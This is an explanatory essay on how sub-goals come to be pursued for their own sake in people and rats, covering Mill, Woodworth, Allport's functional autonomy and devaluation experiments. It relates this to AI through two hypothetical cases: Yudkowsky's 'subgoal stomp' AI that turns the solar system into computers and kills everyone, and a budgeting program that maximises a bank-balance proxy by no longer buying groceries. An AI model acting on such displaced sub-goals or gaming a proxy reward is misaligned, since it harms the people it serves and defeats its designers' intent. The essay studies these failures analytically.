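# Learned sub-goals that outlast their original drives, in people and in artificial agents

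## The claim and its terms

People often come to want something for its own sake that they first wanted only as a means to something else. The usual example is money. A young worker learns that wages buy food and shelter, and decades later, with both long secure, still saves most of the wage. People can come to value good workmanship or skill at a game in the same way. Philosophers and psychologists have written about such wants since the nineteenth century, mostly to explain where adult motives come from. AI researchers took up the subject later, because artificial agents can also learn intermediate goals while pursuing the ones their designers give them.

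The claim at issue has three parts:

1. People pursue things that began as means and have since come loose from the drives, such as hunger or the wish for company, that first made them worth pursuing.
2. People still satisfy those drives to some extent. The miser eats.
3. A machine that learned its goals in a similar way could get its priorities wrong as people do.

These claims can be true or false independently. Even if misers are only insuring against a bad year, so that their hoarding still serves its original drives, a machine could misorder its goals through some process with no human counterpart. And many well-documented misers would prove little about machines unless the machines learned in a relevantly similar way.

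The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave an early, clear statement of the human part of the claim in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, yet the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing while the desires it could serve are "falling off". He attributed this to association, because money has accompanied so many satisfactions that people come to want it directly. The psychologist Robert Woodworth offered a different explanation in *Dynamic Psychology* (1918). He separated the "mechanism" of an action (how a baseball pitcher aims) from its "drive" (why he is pitching at all), and argued that mechanisms can become drives. A man goes into business for the money, masters its problems, and finds that he now goes to work for the problems themselves. Hunger, fear and sex "continue in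 force", Woodworth added, but no longer account for everything the man does. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, went further and called the remaining bond between an adult motive and its origin "historical, not functional". The machine part of the claim came much later. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the name "subgoal stomp" for the case where an intermediate goal overrides the goal it was meant to serve. In his example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone who might have wanted the proof.

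Mill and Woodworth describe different processes. Mill's process, association, requires only that money and satisfaction repeatedly occur together. Woodworth's requires difficulty, because an activity holds people's interest while they are getting good at it and loses their interest once it has become automatic. A man who counts his coins every night fits Mill's account better than Woodworth's, because counting coins soon becomes automatic.

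### Drives, ends and means

Take a woman, Ruth, who grew up short of food and began saving money so that she would always be able to eat.

Her hunger is a **drive**, a built-in source of motivation, as are thirst and the avoidance of pain. In *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people acquire what they want, Rigoli (2026) also finds evidence that very young children have drives beyond bodily need, towards other people and novelty. Woodworth used the word more loosely and counted an interest in chess as a drive. Here it covers only the built-in sources.

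An **end** is something an agent values for itself, and a **means** is something the agent pursues because it leads to an end. Writers on AI usually call these "terminal goals" and "instrumental goals". One thing can be both. Rigoli's example is a person who enjoys running and also runs to stay healthy. Ruth may enjoy having money and also need it for food. This makes ends hard for an observer to identify. As long as the money still buys Ruth's dinner, the fact that she saves is no evidence that she values money for itself.

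A **sub-goal** is an intermediate state that an agent pursues, at least at first, as a means to something else. Getting to work, collecting the wage and banking a tenth of it are all sub-goals in Ruth's plan.

A **learned reward**, which psychologists call a "conditioned reinforcer", is a once neutral thing that an animal, person or program now works for because it was paired with reward. In the standard demonstration, as Rigoli describes it, experimenters show rats a light just before food arrives, and later give them a lever that only turns on the light. The rats press it repeatedly. Money seems to be the obvious human example. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought it had special power because people pair it with many different rewards, not only food, but Rigoli reports that experiments have given this explanation modest support at best.

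Two further terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. A **reward function** is the rule that says how good each state is in itself. A **value function** is an estimate of how much future reward each state leads to. Say that for Ruth a meal has a reward of 10 and money in the bank has a reward of 0. If banked money gives her nine chances in ten of a meal she would otherwise miss, then (ignoring any discount for delay)

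value of banked money = its own reward + 0.9 × reward of the meal = 0 + 9 = 9.

So the money has high value but no reward. A second Ruth, whose reward function gives 4 points for banked money itself, would behave the same way while both women are hungry. If the reward of the meal fell to 0, the money would be worth nothing to the original Ruth, but it would still be worth 4 to the second, who would keep saving.

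In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use "conflation" to describe a reward function that rewards states people want only for what they lead to. They construct a case in which a slight conflation makes a machine behave very badly. Rigoli argues that the same thing happens in animals and people as a normal part of learning, when the stored value of a cue enters the reward function, and suggests that it may have evolved because it simplifies decisions.

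### Tied, lagging and detached sub-goals

Suppose, artificially, that Ruth saves money only to buy food, and that she then takes a job with free meals for life. Does she keep saving?

If she stops saving on the day she understands the terms of the job, the saving was a **tied** sub-goal. She works out its worth afresh from the end it serves, so it loses its worth as soon as that end no longer needs it. Yudkowsky likewise defines a subgoal as a state "whose desirability is contingent on its predicted outcome". In his example, an event with an 83% chance of bringing about something worth 14.81 is itself worth 12.29. If the value of the outcome drops to 10.06, the value of the event drops to 8.35. According to *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instrumental goals in a well-functioning mind last only while they are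 useful.

Ruth may instead have a stored sense, built up over years, that money is worth having, which she does not recalculate when the facts change. She keeps saving for a while, then draws some money out and finds that it buys her no meal she would not have had anyway. After a few such disappointments, she stops saving. This is a **lagging** sub-goal, one whose stored worth changes only when the agent experiences the consequences again. Yudkowsky lists a version of it among possible faults in an AI, where a change in the main goals is slow to reach the subgoals, leaving some out of date.

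If Ruth is still saving five years after all those disappointments, the sub-goal is **detached**, meaning that she still pursues it though she has had the chance to learn that it no longer serves the original end.

This three-way split is a working distinction, and its labels are not standard terms in psychology or AI research. The line between lagging and detached is somewhat imprecise because it depends on a judgment about how much experience counts as a fair chance to learn.

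We can call a sub-goal detached without saying what now keeps it going. Ruth may have found a new use for the money, such as a nephew's schooling. Yudkowsky notes that a subgoal cut loose from one parent goal can attach to another, and in that case her saving is detached from eating but tied to the nephew. She may instead want the money for itself, or she may be saving out of habit, as Mill observed that people keep doing things out of habit when they no longer desire them.

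Philosophers have argued over whether Mill could consistently allow that last possibility. He held that people desire only happiness, and tried to account for the miser by saying that money had become part of the miser's happiness, so that wanting it is "not a different thing from the desire of happiness". In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called this a glaring contradiction, because if people desire money in itself, then pleasure is not the only thing they desire. Moore seems right about the logic. But the dispute is about how to describe Ruth's desire, and she keeps saving whichever description is correct.

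### The devaluation test

Experimenters cannot ask a rat why it presses a lever, and people's answers about their own motives are not always reliable. The devaluation test gets round this by changing the worth of the reward and watching what happens to the behaviour. It has three steps:

1. Train the agent to do something that leads to a reward.
2. Make the reward worthless, away from the place where the agent earned it. With food, experimenters either let the animal eat its fill or pair the food with lithium chloride, a chemical that makes it sick.
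3. Put the agent back in the original situation, give it no reward, and count how often it still acts.

The animal should stop pursuing a tied sub-goal at once in step 3. The experimenter withholds the reward because an animal that receives the now worthless food can learn from it during the test, and the experiment would then measure that new learning instead of what the animal had learned beforehand.

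The same precaution limits what the test can show. An agent with a lagging sub-goal keeps going because it has not yet experienced the consequences, and the test is designed to keep it from doing so. An agent with a detached sub-goal also keeps going, so the two look identical over a few minutes.

In an experiment published in 1992 and described by Rigoli, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed one group until it was full. When the lever produced nothing, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats gave up after a few trials. On Rigoli's reading, they had only ever eaten this food while hungry, and had to taste it when full to learn that it was not worth working for. Their early pressing therefore doesn't show that the lever had gained a value independent of hunger. The out-of-date estimate may have been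 of the food's value, not the lever's, and a rat that worked out the lever's value afresh from that estimate would also have pressed. To rule out a tied sub-goal, the experimenter has to make sure the animal knows the reward is worthless before the test begins.

One way to do that is to pair the food with sickness, as Parkinson and colleagues did in 2005 with rats that had learned to associate a visual cue with sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, which Rigoli takes as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself. The result is good evidence against a purely tied sub-goal, but it does not show detachment, because the rats had learned that the sugar was bad without yet learning that the cue no longer led to anything good. In other experiments that Rigoli cites, animals gradually stop working for a learned reward after encountering it many times with nothing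 following, as one would expect if its value were merely lagging.

Showing detachment therefore requires a longer test, in which the agent repeatedly experiences the consequences and continues anyway. For Ruth, that means years of free dinners and a bank book she can use.

### Mistaken by what standard?

The third part of the claim is about getting priorities wrong, and a ranking of goals can only be wrong by some standard. Mill's standard was the general happiness. He thought life would be "a poor thing" without acquired desires, and objected to the love of money only past the point where it did more harm than good to that happiness. Writers on this subject more often rely on one of four other standards, though not always openly.

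Ruth's saving is at worst pointless when judged by her drives, since she eats free meals and can bank her whole wage without going hungry. But if she also turns down every evening out with friends because it costs money, and is lonely, she has made a mistake, because the wish for company is also a drive.

**Her own considered judgement.** Suppose Ruth has thought about her lonely evenings and accepts them because she means to leave the town a library. Her saving then conflicts with her drives but not with her judgement. If instead she is well fed and has plenty of company, but wishes she could stop saving and cannot, her saving conflicts only with her judgement. Mill describes this second case when he writes of habits that operate against a person's "deliberate preference".

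Ruth has done badly by the standard of reproductive success if she spends nothing on raising children and leaves everything to a library, even if she is well fed and content with her choice. Many other people have done badly by it too. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, points out that wants such as health, status and curiosity originally served genetic fitness, but that people do not have fitness itself as a goal. Hunger is also only a means by this standard, so an agent could satisfy every drive it has and still fail.

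**The designer's intention.** Ruth has no designer, so this example gives her job to a budgeting program. Its designer wants her own household fed, but trains the program on a reward that rises with the bank balance. This is a **proxy reward**, a reward that differs from what the designer wants. The program stops buying groceries, which scores very well on the reward but is a serious mistake given what the designer intended.

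Comparisons between people and machines often judge the two by different standards. A miser is mistaken, if at all, by the standard of his own drives or judgement, while people usually judge a machine by what somebody else wanted from it. Yudkowsky used the term "subgoal stomp" for two different faults. In the first, the AI has the right main goal but doesn't look far enough ahead to see that a subgoal will wreck it. In the second, the designer gives the AI a main goal that was only a subgoal in the designer's own mind, such as proving the Riemann Hypothesis. The Alignment Forum's wiki now uses the term mainly for a third case, in which a subgoal replaces the main goal inside the agent. Its example is a workaholic who set out to get rich for the sake of a better life and ended up caring only about the money. Ruth's case resembles this third one. In the second, no subgoal has replaced the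 machine's main goal, and it is the designer who confused a means with an end.

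## Allport's case that motives outlive their origins

In the 1930s, psychologists often explained an adult interest, such as collecting ornaments, by looking for an instinct behind it. By Allport's account, William McDougall, a prominent defender of instincts, traced both a collector's enthusiasm and an old philanthropist's kindness to the parental instinct. Allport rejected this doctrine. He proposed that adult motives are "self-sustaining, contemporary systems" that grew out of earlier motives but no longer draw on them, and he called this **functional autonomy**. He wrote that a tree's life is continuous with that of its seed, but the seed no longer feeds the tree.

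The weaker reading of Allport's thesis is that an adult motive no longer depends on the drive that first produced it, and the stronger reading is that it no longer depends on any drive at all. A man who first went to sea for wages and now sails for the company of the crew fits only the weaker reading. Allport wanted the stronger one, because a believer in instincts could accept the weaker one by saying that a motive sometimes passes from one instinct to another. Most of his evidence, however, supports only the weaker reading.

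### The sailor, the miser and other everyday cases

Allport's opening example is a sailor who learned to love the sea while earning his living on it. He is now a wealthy banker, and he longs for the sea more than ever. A sceptic could explain the banker's longing in three other ways:

- Sailing serves another current drive, such as the wish for company or for novelty.
- The old attraction is fading, but slowly.
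- He liked the sea from his first voyage. The wage got him aboard, but it was never the reason he enjoyed being there.

Allport would answer the slow-fading explanation by saying that the former sailor's longing for the sea grows stronger with time. This is a weak answer, because a man who works in a bank has no occasion to learn that sailing no longer earns him money, so even a sub-goal that fades once it stops being rewarded would persist. A banker who sailed unpaid every weekend for twenty years would be better evidence. *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory* (Connelly, 1973), a doctoral thesis on Allport's dispute with one of his critics, retells the story with a man who does sail whenever he can. Even so, early enjoyment seems the most likely explanation for the sailor's longing, and nothing in the story counts against it.

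The miser learned thrift when he was poor and hoards more every year, though he no longer needs to. He may still be serving his original drive, since someone who has been destitute has reason to think it could happen again. It is also hard to rule out that the motive is just slow to fade, because a man who never spends his hoard never finds out that he could do without it. The least plausible of the three explanations is that he enjoyed thrift from the start, since few people do while poverty is forcing it on them.

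Allport's workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money and neither his security nor anyone's praise depends on it. This is better evidence against the idea that such motives are only fading slowly, because he keeps working carefully after repeatedly losing money by it. But Allport also pointed out that a dog goes on salivating at a bell if food comes with it at least sometimes, and praise from one customer in twenty may sustain the workman's care in the same way. The workman may also have enjoyed good work from the start. The economist Thorstein Veblen thought workmanship was an instinct. Allport thought Veblen had mistaken a strong acquired motive for an innate one, but he described no observation that would settle the matter. He argued that if workmanship, curiosity and maternal conduct are not instincts, they must be autonomous. That doesn't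 follow, because a motive can be acquired and still depend on a drive, as a hungry rat's interest in a lever may.

Allport also describes a businessman, secure for years, who works himself into illness and sometimes back into poverty for the sake of his plans. If he first worked to escape poverty, his work is now defeating its original purpose. Unless he misjudged a risk, he must be working for something else. That could be the plans themselves, as Allport believed, or his standing among other businessmen. Allport doesn't say whether the man would carry on if nobody else knew or cared.

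Allport's most carefully constructed case is a mother who does not want her child. At first she looks after him only because she fears the neighbours and the law, has a habit of doing any job well, and hopes for support in old age. She comes to love him. Allport then takes away nearly all the original reasons. The child grows up incompetent or criminal and drains her resources, the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, and the law no longer holds her responsible. She sticks to him anyway. This resembles a devaluation test that goes on for years, so it is unlikely that her original motives have left behind a habit that is slowly fading. The case is much weaker evidence against the possibility that another current drive sustains her care. Allport says that the parental instinct "seems wholly lacking" in the young mother, but a drive can be built in and still need months of contact with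 a child to awaken it. On that account, her care no longer depends on her fear of the neighbours and now depends on a drive she had all along.

None of these people is a recorded individual. Allport says that the sailor "may have" acquired his love of the sea through work and that the miser "perhaps" learned thrift through need, so he supposes both where the motive came from and that the original need later disappeared. He also doesn't count the sailors who were glad to leave the sea, or the poor people who stopped being thrifty once they had money. Familiar types like these make the thesis easy to recognise, but they don't show how often it is true.

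Case histories of real people avoid the first of these problems. Allport cites W. E. Leonard, who described his intense phobia in *The Locomotive God* (1927). Leonard traced the fear to a locomotive that had frightened him, with good reason, in early childhood. Knowing this did not relieve the fear, and he could not explain why he was still frightened. The case is good evidence that a motive can survive a person's understanding of its origin. But it does little to show that the motive has become independent of that origin, because someone who avoids what he fears rarely stays long enough to learn that it is harmless.

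### What the experiments can show

Allport thought that the evidence took on a sharper outline in experimental and clinical studies.

The first human experiments Allport cites involve interrupted tasks. He reports that Bluma Zeigarnik (1927) found that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones, and that Maria Ovsiankina (1928) found that they return to an interrupted task even against considerable opposition. This happened even with trivial tasks that people took up casually. Allport concluded that completing the task had become a "quasi-need" that didn't depend on rivalry, self-assertion or any other basic need. The experiments suggest that a goal can very quickly acquire some motivating force of its own. But an experimenter set the tasks, so people may have wanted to look competent or to oblige. The motivating force also ends when the task does, whereas Allport needed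 evidence of motives that last for decades after their purpose is gone.

According to Allport, C. E. Smith showed in 1934 that a conditioned fear (one learned by association) is harder to remove after twenty-four hours than straight away, which is why drivers are advised to drive again immediately after an accident. This counts against the simplest version of slow fading, in which a learned motive weakens merely because time passes. But it doesn't show that the fear is permanent, and a lagging sub-goal would not weaken with time alone either.

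In a 1917 experiment by J. D. Dodgson, rats learned a habit only when they were hungry and afterwards often performed it when full. This is uncertain support for Allport, because Dodgson's rats, like Balleine's, may not yet have tasted the food when full. The next section covers the controlled experiments on this. H. C. Gilhousen (1933) found that rats trained on a long, difficult path kept using it for a time after they had learned a short, easy one. Those rats still wanted what was at the end of the path, so the result is evidence that a route can persist, but not that a motive can outlive its origin.

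W. C. Olson's scratching experiment is better evidence. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries into a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. He repeated the treatment four days later. From then on, the treated rats made significantly more cleaning movements than untreated ones. A month after the start they still made a great many, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Olson had a comparison group and a physical check that the original cause had gone, which no other experiment on Allport's list appears to have had. The rats had also had weeks to find that there was nothing on their ears. But rats clean themselves anyway, with little effort, and a month may be too short to distinguish a permanent change from a slow decline. Allport acknowledged that the experiment did not show whether the habit lasted.

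Some of his other examples are weaker. He mentions a mollusc that burrows and resurfaces with the tide, and keeps the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. An internal clock would explain this, and there is no reason to think the mollusc has learned to want anything.

Allport cites studies in which ability and interest always go together as evidence that skills can become interests. This correlation doesn't show which comes first, since people also practise what they already like. He also describes a student who takes a course because it is compulsory, pleases his parents or meets at a convenient hour, and who becomes absorbed in the subject for life. The original reasons have clearly stopped mattering, but the student may have enjoyed the subject from the start, and those reasons may only have led him to take the course.

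Industrial research seems to offer a much cleaner test. When employers offered special incentives, workers sped up, and they kept the faster pace after the employers withdrew the incentives. Allport cites no particular study and does not say how long the faster pace lasted. The workers might have kept it up because they hoped the incentives would return or feared that slowing down would look like slacking. Ruling out those explanations would require a follow-up over several years, with no penalty for slowing down.

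### McDougall's objection

McDougall asked why, if mechanisms can turn into drives, habits do not gain driving force as people perfect them. Adults are extremely practised at walking, speaking and dressing, yet they do these things almost entirely for other purposes.

In *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* (1924), McDougall described motor habits as "mere inert machinery" that only an impulse from an instinct can set going. He thought sentiments, such as love for a particular person, do move people, but only because they contain instincts. He would presumably have said that the mother's love motivates her because it contains the parental instinct, while her skill at folding clothes doesn't motivate her because it contains no instinct.

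Allport conceded much of this objection, calling it cogent enough to show that Woodworth's formula, "mechanisms may become drives", was inadequate. He proposed instead that only unfinished mechanisms drive people. A child learning to walk walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver wants to master the car. Once the skill is automatic, both use it to get somewhere. Lasting interests keep their force because people can never complete them. For example, a scholar never solves all his problems, and a craftsman never perfects his skill.

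This answers the objection about walking, but it narrows the thesis a good deal and leaves much of Allport's own evidence unexplained. Dodgson's full rats were performing a habit they had already learned. Olson's rats had nothing to perfect in scratching their ears, and a phobia is not a skill that anyone is trying to improve. If only unfinished skills and interests drive behaviour, these examples need some other explanation. Allport could still include the miser by saying that a hoard is never complete, but then almost any persistent motive would count as unfinished. He also weakened the new rule in a footnote, where he allowed that some people like walking, talking or dressing for its own sake, even though most adults perfected those skills long ago.

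If people generally feel pulled to finish what they start and to improve at what they do badly, that pull may itself be a drive. Infants show something like it before they have had much chance to learn it. McDougall, who by then recognised thirteen major instincts, could have added this pull as a fourteenth and cited the scholar and the craftsman as examples. The stronger reading of Allport's thesis would then fail, but the weaker reading would hold, because their interests would still have outlived the wages or praise that started them.

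McDougall's own position is no easier to test, because he can nearly always find one of his thirteen instincts in a given sentiment. Allport complained that lists of basic motives hardly agree, and deriving a taste for ornaments from the parental instinct does seem strained.

### Bertocci, McClelland and the revision of 1961

Peter Bertocci, a philosopher at Boston University, published a critique of Allport's theory in 1940, after Allport had read and corrected a draft. Allport replied in the same issue, and they continued to argue until Allport's death in 1967. According to Connelly, a central issue was how the theory could account for the unity and continuity of a person. If each adult motive sustains itself independently of its origins, it is unclear what makes the motives belong to one person, or what connects the adult with the child. Even if this objection is right, it doesn't settle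 whether the miser's hoarding outlives his hunger. It is more relevant to how people set priorities, because someone with many independent motives still needs a way to rank them.

In his reply, Allport argued that it is more reasonable to take a motive "at its face value" unless someone proves that an instinct lies behind it, and that such proofs are rare. This is a fair answer to a theorist who insists on an instinct in every case. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that no current drive sustains the motive, because nobody had proved that either.

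The psychologist David McClelland took the slow-fading explanation further in *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon* (1942). Extinction is the gradual weakening of a learned response after its reward stops. Much of Allport's animal evidence fits this well. The rats used the long path "for a time", and Olson stopped counting too early to show whether the scratching would end. Extinction happens only when the agent acts and gets no reward, so it can also explain why people keep an old motive for decades if they never act on it. The mother is harder to explain this way because she acts on her motive every day.

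Allport later partly conceded this point, though not explicitly to McClelland. In *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), as Connelly describes it, he divided functional autonomy into two kinds. "Perseverative" autonomy covers rat behavior, addictions and routines, where a mechanism started by one motive keeps itself going "at least for a time", which is compatible with slow fading. "Propriate" autonomy covers interests, values and a person's self-image. Allport considered this kind much more important, but admitted that it depended on philosophical assumptions about human nature. He also listed motives that are not autonomous at all, including drives, reflexes, habits and some neuroses, although neuroses had been one of his nine kinds of evidence in 1937.

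Allport now defined functional autonomy as an acquired system of motivation whose tensions are "not of the same kind" as those it developed from. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) still use that definition in an encyclopedia entry. Read literally, the definition requires only the weaker thesis, since the tension of loneliness is not of the same kind as the tension of hunger. Allport conceded that there was no simple test for whether a motive was autonomous, and that motives could be autonomous to different degrees. He also could not explain how the change comes about, except by attributing it to the purposive nature of human beings, and he hoped for progress in neurology.

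### Which of these people have their priorities wrong?

Allport regarded functional autonomy as a normal and often good part of growing up. A child starts life completely selfish, he wrote, and would stay "wolfish and piggish" if its motives could not change. A hostess who at first only pretends to enjoy her guests can become fond of the role and miss it when it ends. But he also used the principle to explain phobias and shell-shock, so an autonomous motive can help or harm the person who has it.

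We reach different verdicts on Allport's cases depending on whether we assess them by the person's drives or by the person's own considered judgement, two of the four standards from the previous section. The table includes two more of his examples: a person used to city life who cannot settle on a quiet island farm, and the chemist Louis Pasteur, who for long periods forgot food, sleep, health and family in his research.

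| Case | By the person's drives | By the person's own considered judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-sailor, absorbed student | No mistake | No sign of regret |
| Workman | He loses some income, but no drive clearly goes unmet | Apparently no mistake |
| Miser | A mistake only if he goes without | Allport does not say |
| Businessman | A mistake, since he loses his health and sometimes his security | Allport does not say |
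| City-dweller | A mistake if health suffers | A mistake, since reason favours the simpler life |
| Leonard's phobia | Distress with no danger to avoid | A mistake, since he sought relief from it |
| Mother | Costly, unless caring for the child satisfies a drive of its own | Probably no mistake |
| Pasteur | A mistake for long periods | Probably no mistake |

Allport's accounts of the miser and the businessman are incomplete because he describes what they do but not what they think of it on reflection. Two businessmen may work identical days even though one would choose the same life again and the other wishes he could stop.

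Pasteur and the businessman neglect many of the same drives. Someone who admires Pasteur and pities the businessman is probably judging them by how much their work was worth to other people. That is close to Mill's standard of the general happiness, and it has little to do with whether either man's motive had outlived its origin.

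## Animal experiments on learned rewards

Allport had to assume that his miser once needed money and later stopped needing it. Researchers working with rats can control both conditions. They decide what a rat learns to want and why, then remove the reason and measure what the rat does. However, the wants they study are much smaller than the miser's, such as an interest in seeing a light come on, and the tests last only minutes or days.

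### Working for a light

In the basic experiment on learned rewards, rats first see a light come on before food arrives, and later press a lever that produces only the light. *The amygdala*, a review of research on that brain region, describes a stricter version in which the rat gets two levers it has never seen, one that briefly turns on the light and one that does nothing. Because the levers are new, the rat cannot be pressing out of an old habit, and the second lever shows how much it would press without the light.

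A rat that presses for the light may still be after the food, though, because the light has always come before food and the rat has no reason yet to think this has changed. Rigoli raises this objection himself. To address this possibility, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005, *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*) made their rats associate the sugar water with sickness before giving them the lever. The rats still pressed for the cue.

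*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar experiment with 11 rats. For two to three weeks, hungry rats saw or heard a 30-second cue and then received three flavoured sugar pellets. They were also given a control cue that gave them no reason to expect anything. One group then ate the pellets in their home cages for ten minutes and was injected with lithium chloride straight afterwards. The other group had the same injections on days when they had not eaten the pellets. After two or three rounds, the first group refused to eat the pellets.

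Burke and colleagues then took the food cup out of the box and put in two new devices, levers or chains. About every other response on one device turned on the food cue for one second, while the other device turned on the control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue than for the control cue (p = 0.043), and those that now refused the pellets worked for it about as much as those that still ate them. With only 11 rats, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in responding. However, in a second experiment, on the effects of brain damage, the 12 undamaged rats also worked for the food cue whether or not they now refused the food.

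A further experiment, on five rats, helps to explain what the cue had gained. Burke and colleagues wanted a cue that the rats would link with a particular flavour but not with good things in general. They first taught the rats that one light meant, for example, banana pellets and another meant grape pellets, which the rats liked equally well. Then they added a new sound to the grape light and delivered banana pellets instead. The rats already expected something good from the grape light, so they could learn from the sound only that the flavour would be banana. They worked for this sound as much as for an ordinary food cue. But Burke and colleagues report that, in a companion experiment, intact rats completely stopped working for such a sound after the experimenters had devalued the pellets.

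So a cue seems able to gain two kinds of value. One depends on the particular food the cue predicts and disappears when that food loses its worth, while the other is a general attractiveness that remains. An ordinary cue, such as the one in Parkinson's experiment, has both, and the general attractiveness is apparently enough to keep a rat working. Rigoli cites another paper by the Burke group, from 2008, in support of Parkinson's result.

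### Has the light become an end?

Rigoli takes Parkinson's result as proof that the cue had become an end in itself, because its stored value had entered the rat's reward function. In his view, the rat then plans to get the cue much as it plans to get food.

The result doesn't require any change in the reward function. In programs that learn from rewards, an action grows stronger when it leads to a state with a higher estimated value than the state before, even if the new state carries no reward of its own. Suppose a rat has learned that a light comes before a meal worth 10 in nine cases out of ten, and has stored a value of 9 for the light, which carries no reward itself. The experimenters then spoil the food. The light is now worth nothing, but the rat has not yet seen it lead to anything bad, so the stored value stays at 9. Pressing the lever takes the rat from a state it values at about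 0 to one it still values at 9, so the press grows stronger. The same is true of Ruth's banked money in the original example, which had high value and no reward, before she finds out that it no longer buys her anything.

Rigoli considers the related objection that a stored value, by definition, cannot be part of a reward function, and calls it too strict. He may be right that this is a matter of definition. But he also accepts that a learned reward stops motivating animals after they have encountered it often enough with nothing following it. An end in his sense, something the animal wants without any thought of what it leads to, can therefore be temporary. During the test, the rat may want the light without thinking of sugar and still stop wanting it a week later. Such a sub-goal still depends on the sugar, but it takes time to fade once the sugar stops coming.

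The Burke experiments hint that a learned reward's value can fade slowly. In the brain study, the undamaged rats' preference for the food cue grew over the three days of testing, though the cue brought no food during those tests. Three half-hour sessions were clearly not enough to erase the cue's value. The results are weak evidence that the value lasts much longer, because the rats were also still learning what the new levers did, which would increase their preference even while the cue's value was falling.

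Balleine's full rats, described in the first section, are the simplest model of a lagging value. They stopped pressing the lever for food only after they had tasted the food while full. This is surprising because hunger is a clear example of a drive, and one might expect rats to stop pressing once they were full, without having to learn anything first.

### Long training

The rats in these experiments had at most a few weeks of training, far less than the decades Allport's miser had. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported that rats with modest training press a lever less after the food it delivers loses its value, even before they get any of that food from the lever again. In 1982 Adams reported that this sensitivity to the food's value declines with further training.

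*Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, a paper that models how several learning systems interact, replots data from a later experiment of this kind. The experimenters trained some rats until they had earned 120 rewards and others until they had earned 360, then devalued the food for half of each group and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered any. At the start of the test, devaluation reduced pressing less in the rats that had earned 360 rewards. But every group pressed less and less as the test went on, so the longer training made the rats slower to respond to a change in the food's value without making them keep pressing a lever that had stopped working.

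Rats' sensitivity to a drop in a reward's value does not decline steadily with training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Before each test, they let the rats eat either the food they had been working for or ordinary chow for an hour, and then counted presses over three minutes. Rats trained for 8 days pressed less after eating the food they had worked for, but rats trained for 2 or 16 days did not. Rats are unlikely to have formed a fixed habit after two days, so a failure to respond to devaluation isn't always a sign of one. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports that, even after limited training, sensitivity also differed between rats rewarded by the number of presses and rats rewarded according to the time that had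 passed.

Heavily trained lever pressing also differs from the behavior of Parkinson's rats, which learned a new action to get the cue. A rat that has been rewarded for hundreds of presses may press because it is in the box with the lever, without wanting anything in particular.

In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, Nelson and Killcross (2013) studied rats given amphetamine, which makes rats form habits sooner. After the food was devalued by pairing it with sickness from lithium chloride, the rats kept pressing a lever that no longer delivered it, as if it had not been devalued. They visited the food tray less, so they had evidently learned that the food was bad. The experimenters then let the lever deliver the food again. Rats that had received only saline in the drug comparison now pressed less, as one would expect if their pressing had lagged behind what they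 had learned about the food. Rats that had received eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing about as much as rats for which the food was still good, although each reward was now food they had learned to associate with sickness.

The eticlopride group comes closest of these results to a detached sub-goal, because the rats experienced the consequences and carried on. But a drug produced this behavior, and it may only have interfered with learning from a bad outcome. A single test session also can't show whether those rats would have stopped within a week.

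### Salt

In the experiments so far, a cue or action lost its value only after the animal had some new experience of it or of the food it led to. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a cue whose value changed without either kind of experience. They taught 12 rats that when a certain metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube would deliver a solution three times as salty as seawater into their mouths. The rats hated the solution. When the lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing.

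After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage, a state none of the rats had ever experienced. The next day they presented the salt lever by itself, without salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, and sniffed, gripped and nibbled it, even though the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They did not approach the sugar lever more than before, and they still ignored the lever that had never been paired with anything.

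If the rats had been relying on a stored value, they would have avoided the salt lever until they had tried the salt again. Robinson and Berridge explain what happened with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In one form it reads

current value of a cue = learned value + log κ + γ × value of what comes next,

where κ stands for the animal's bodily state and γ discounts later events. In the state in which the rat learned about the cue, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value stands. Ignoring what comes next, if the learned value is −3 and sodium shortage raises log κ to 5, the cue is suddenly worth 2. The formula by itself doesn't explain why the change affected the salt lever and not the others. For that, the rat must also remember that this lever means a salty taste, and Robinson and Berridge say as much. In effect,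 the rat combines a memory of what is coming with what its body needs now, which is how a tied sub-goal works.

This is good evidence that a cue's value can change without new experience. It is weaker evidence about wants that outlive their drives, because here a new drive made an unwanted thing attractive. The end of the sodium shortage offers a closer comparison. Some days later, the rats' interest in the lever had dropped sharply and they had partly gone back to avoiding it, although they had not tasted the very salty solution since the day of the test. The lever's appeal seems to have depended on the drive here too. But in the days between, the rats could freely drink a milder salt solution and were drinking less and less of it, so they had a chance to learn that salt had lost its appeal.

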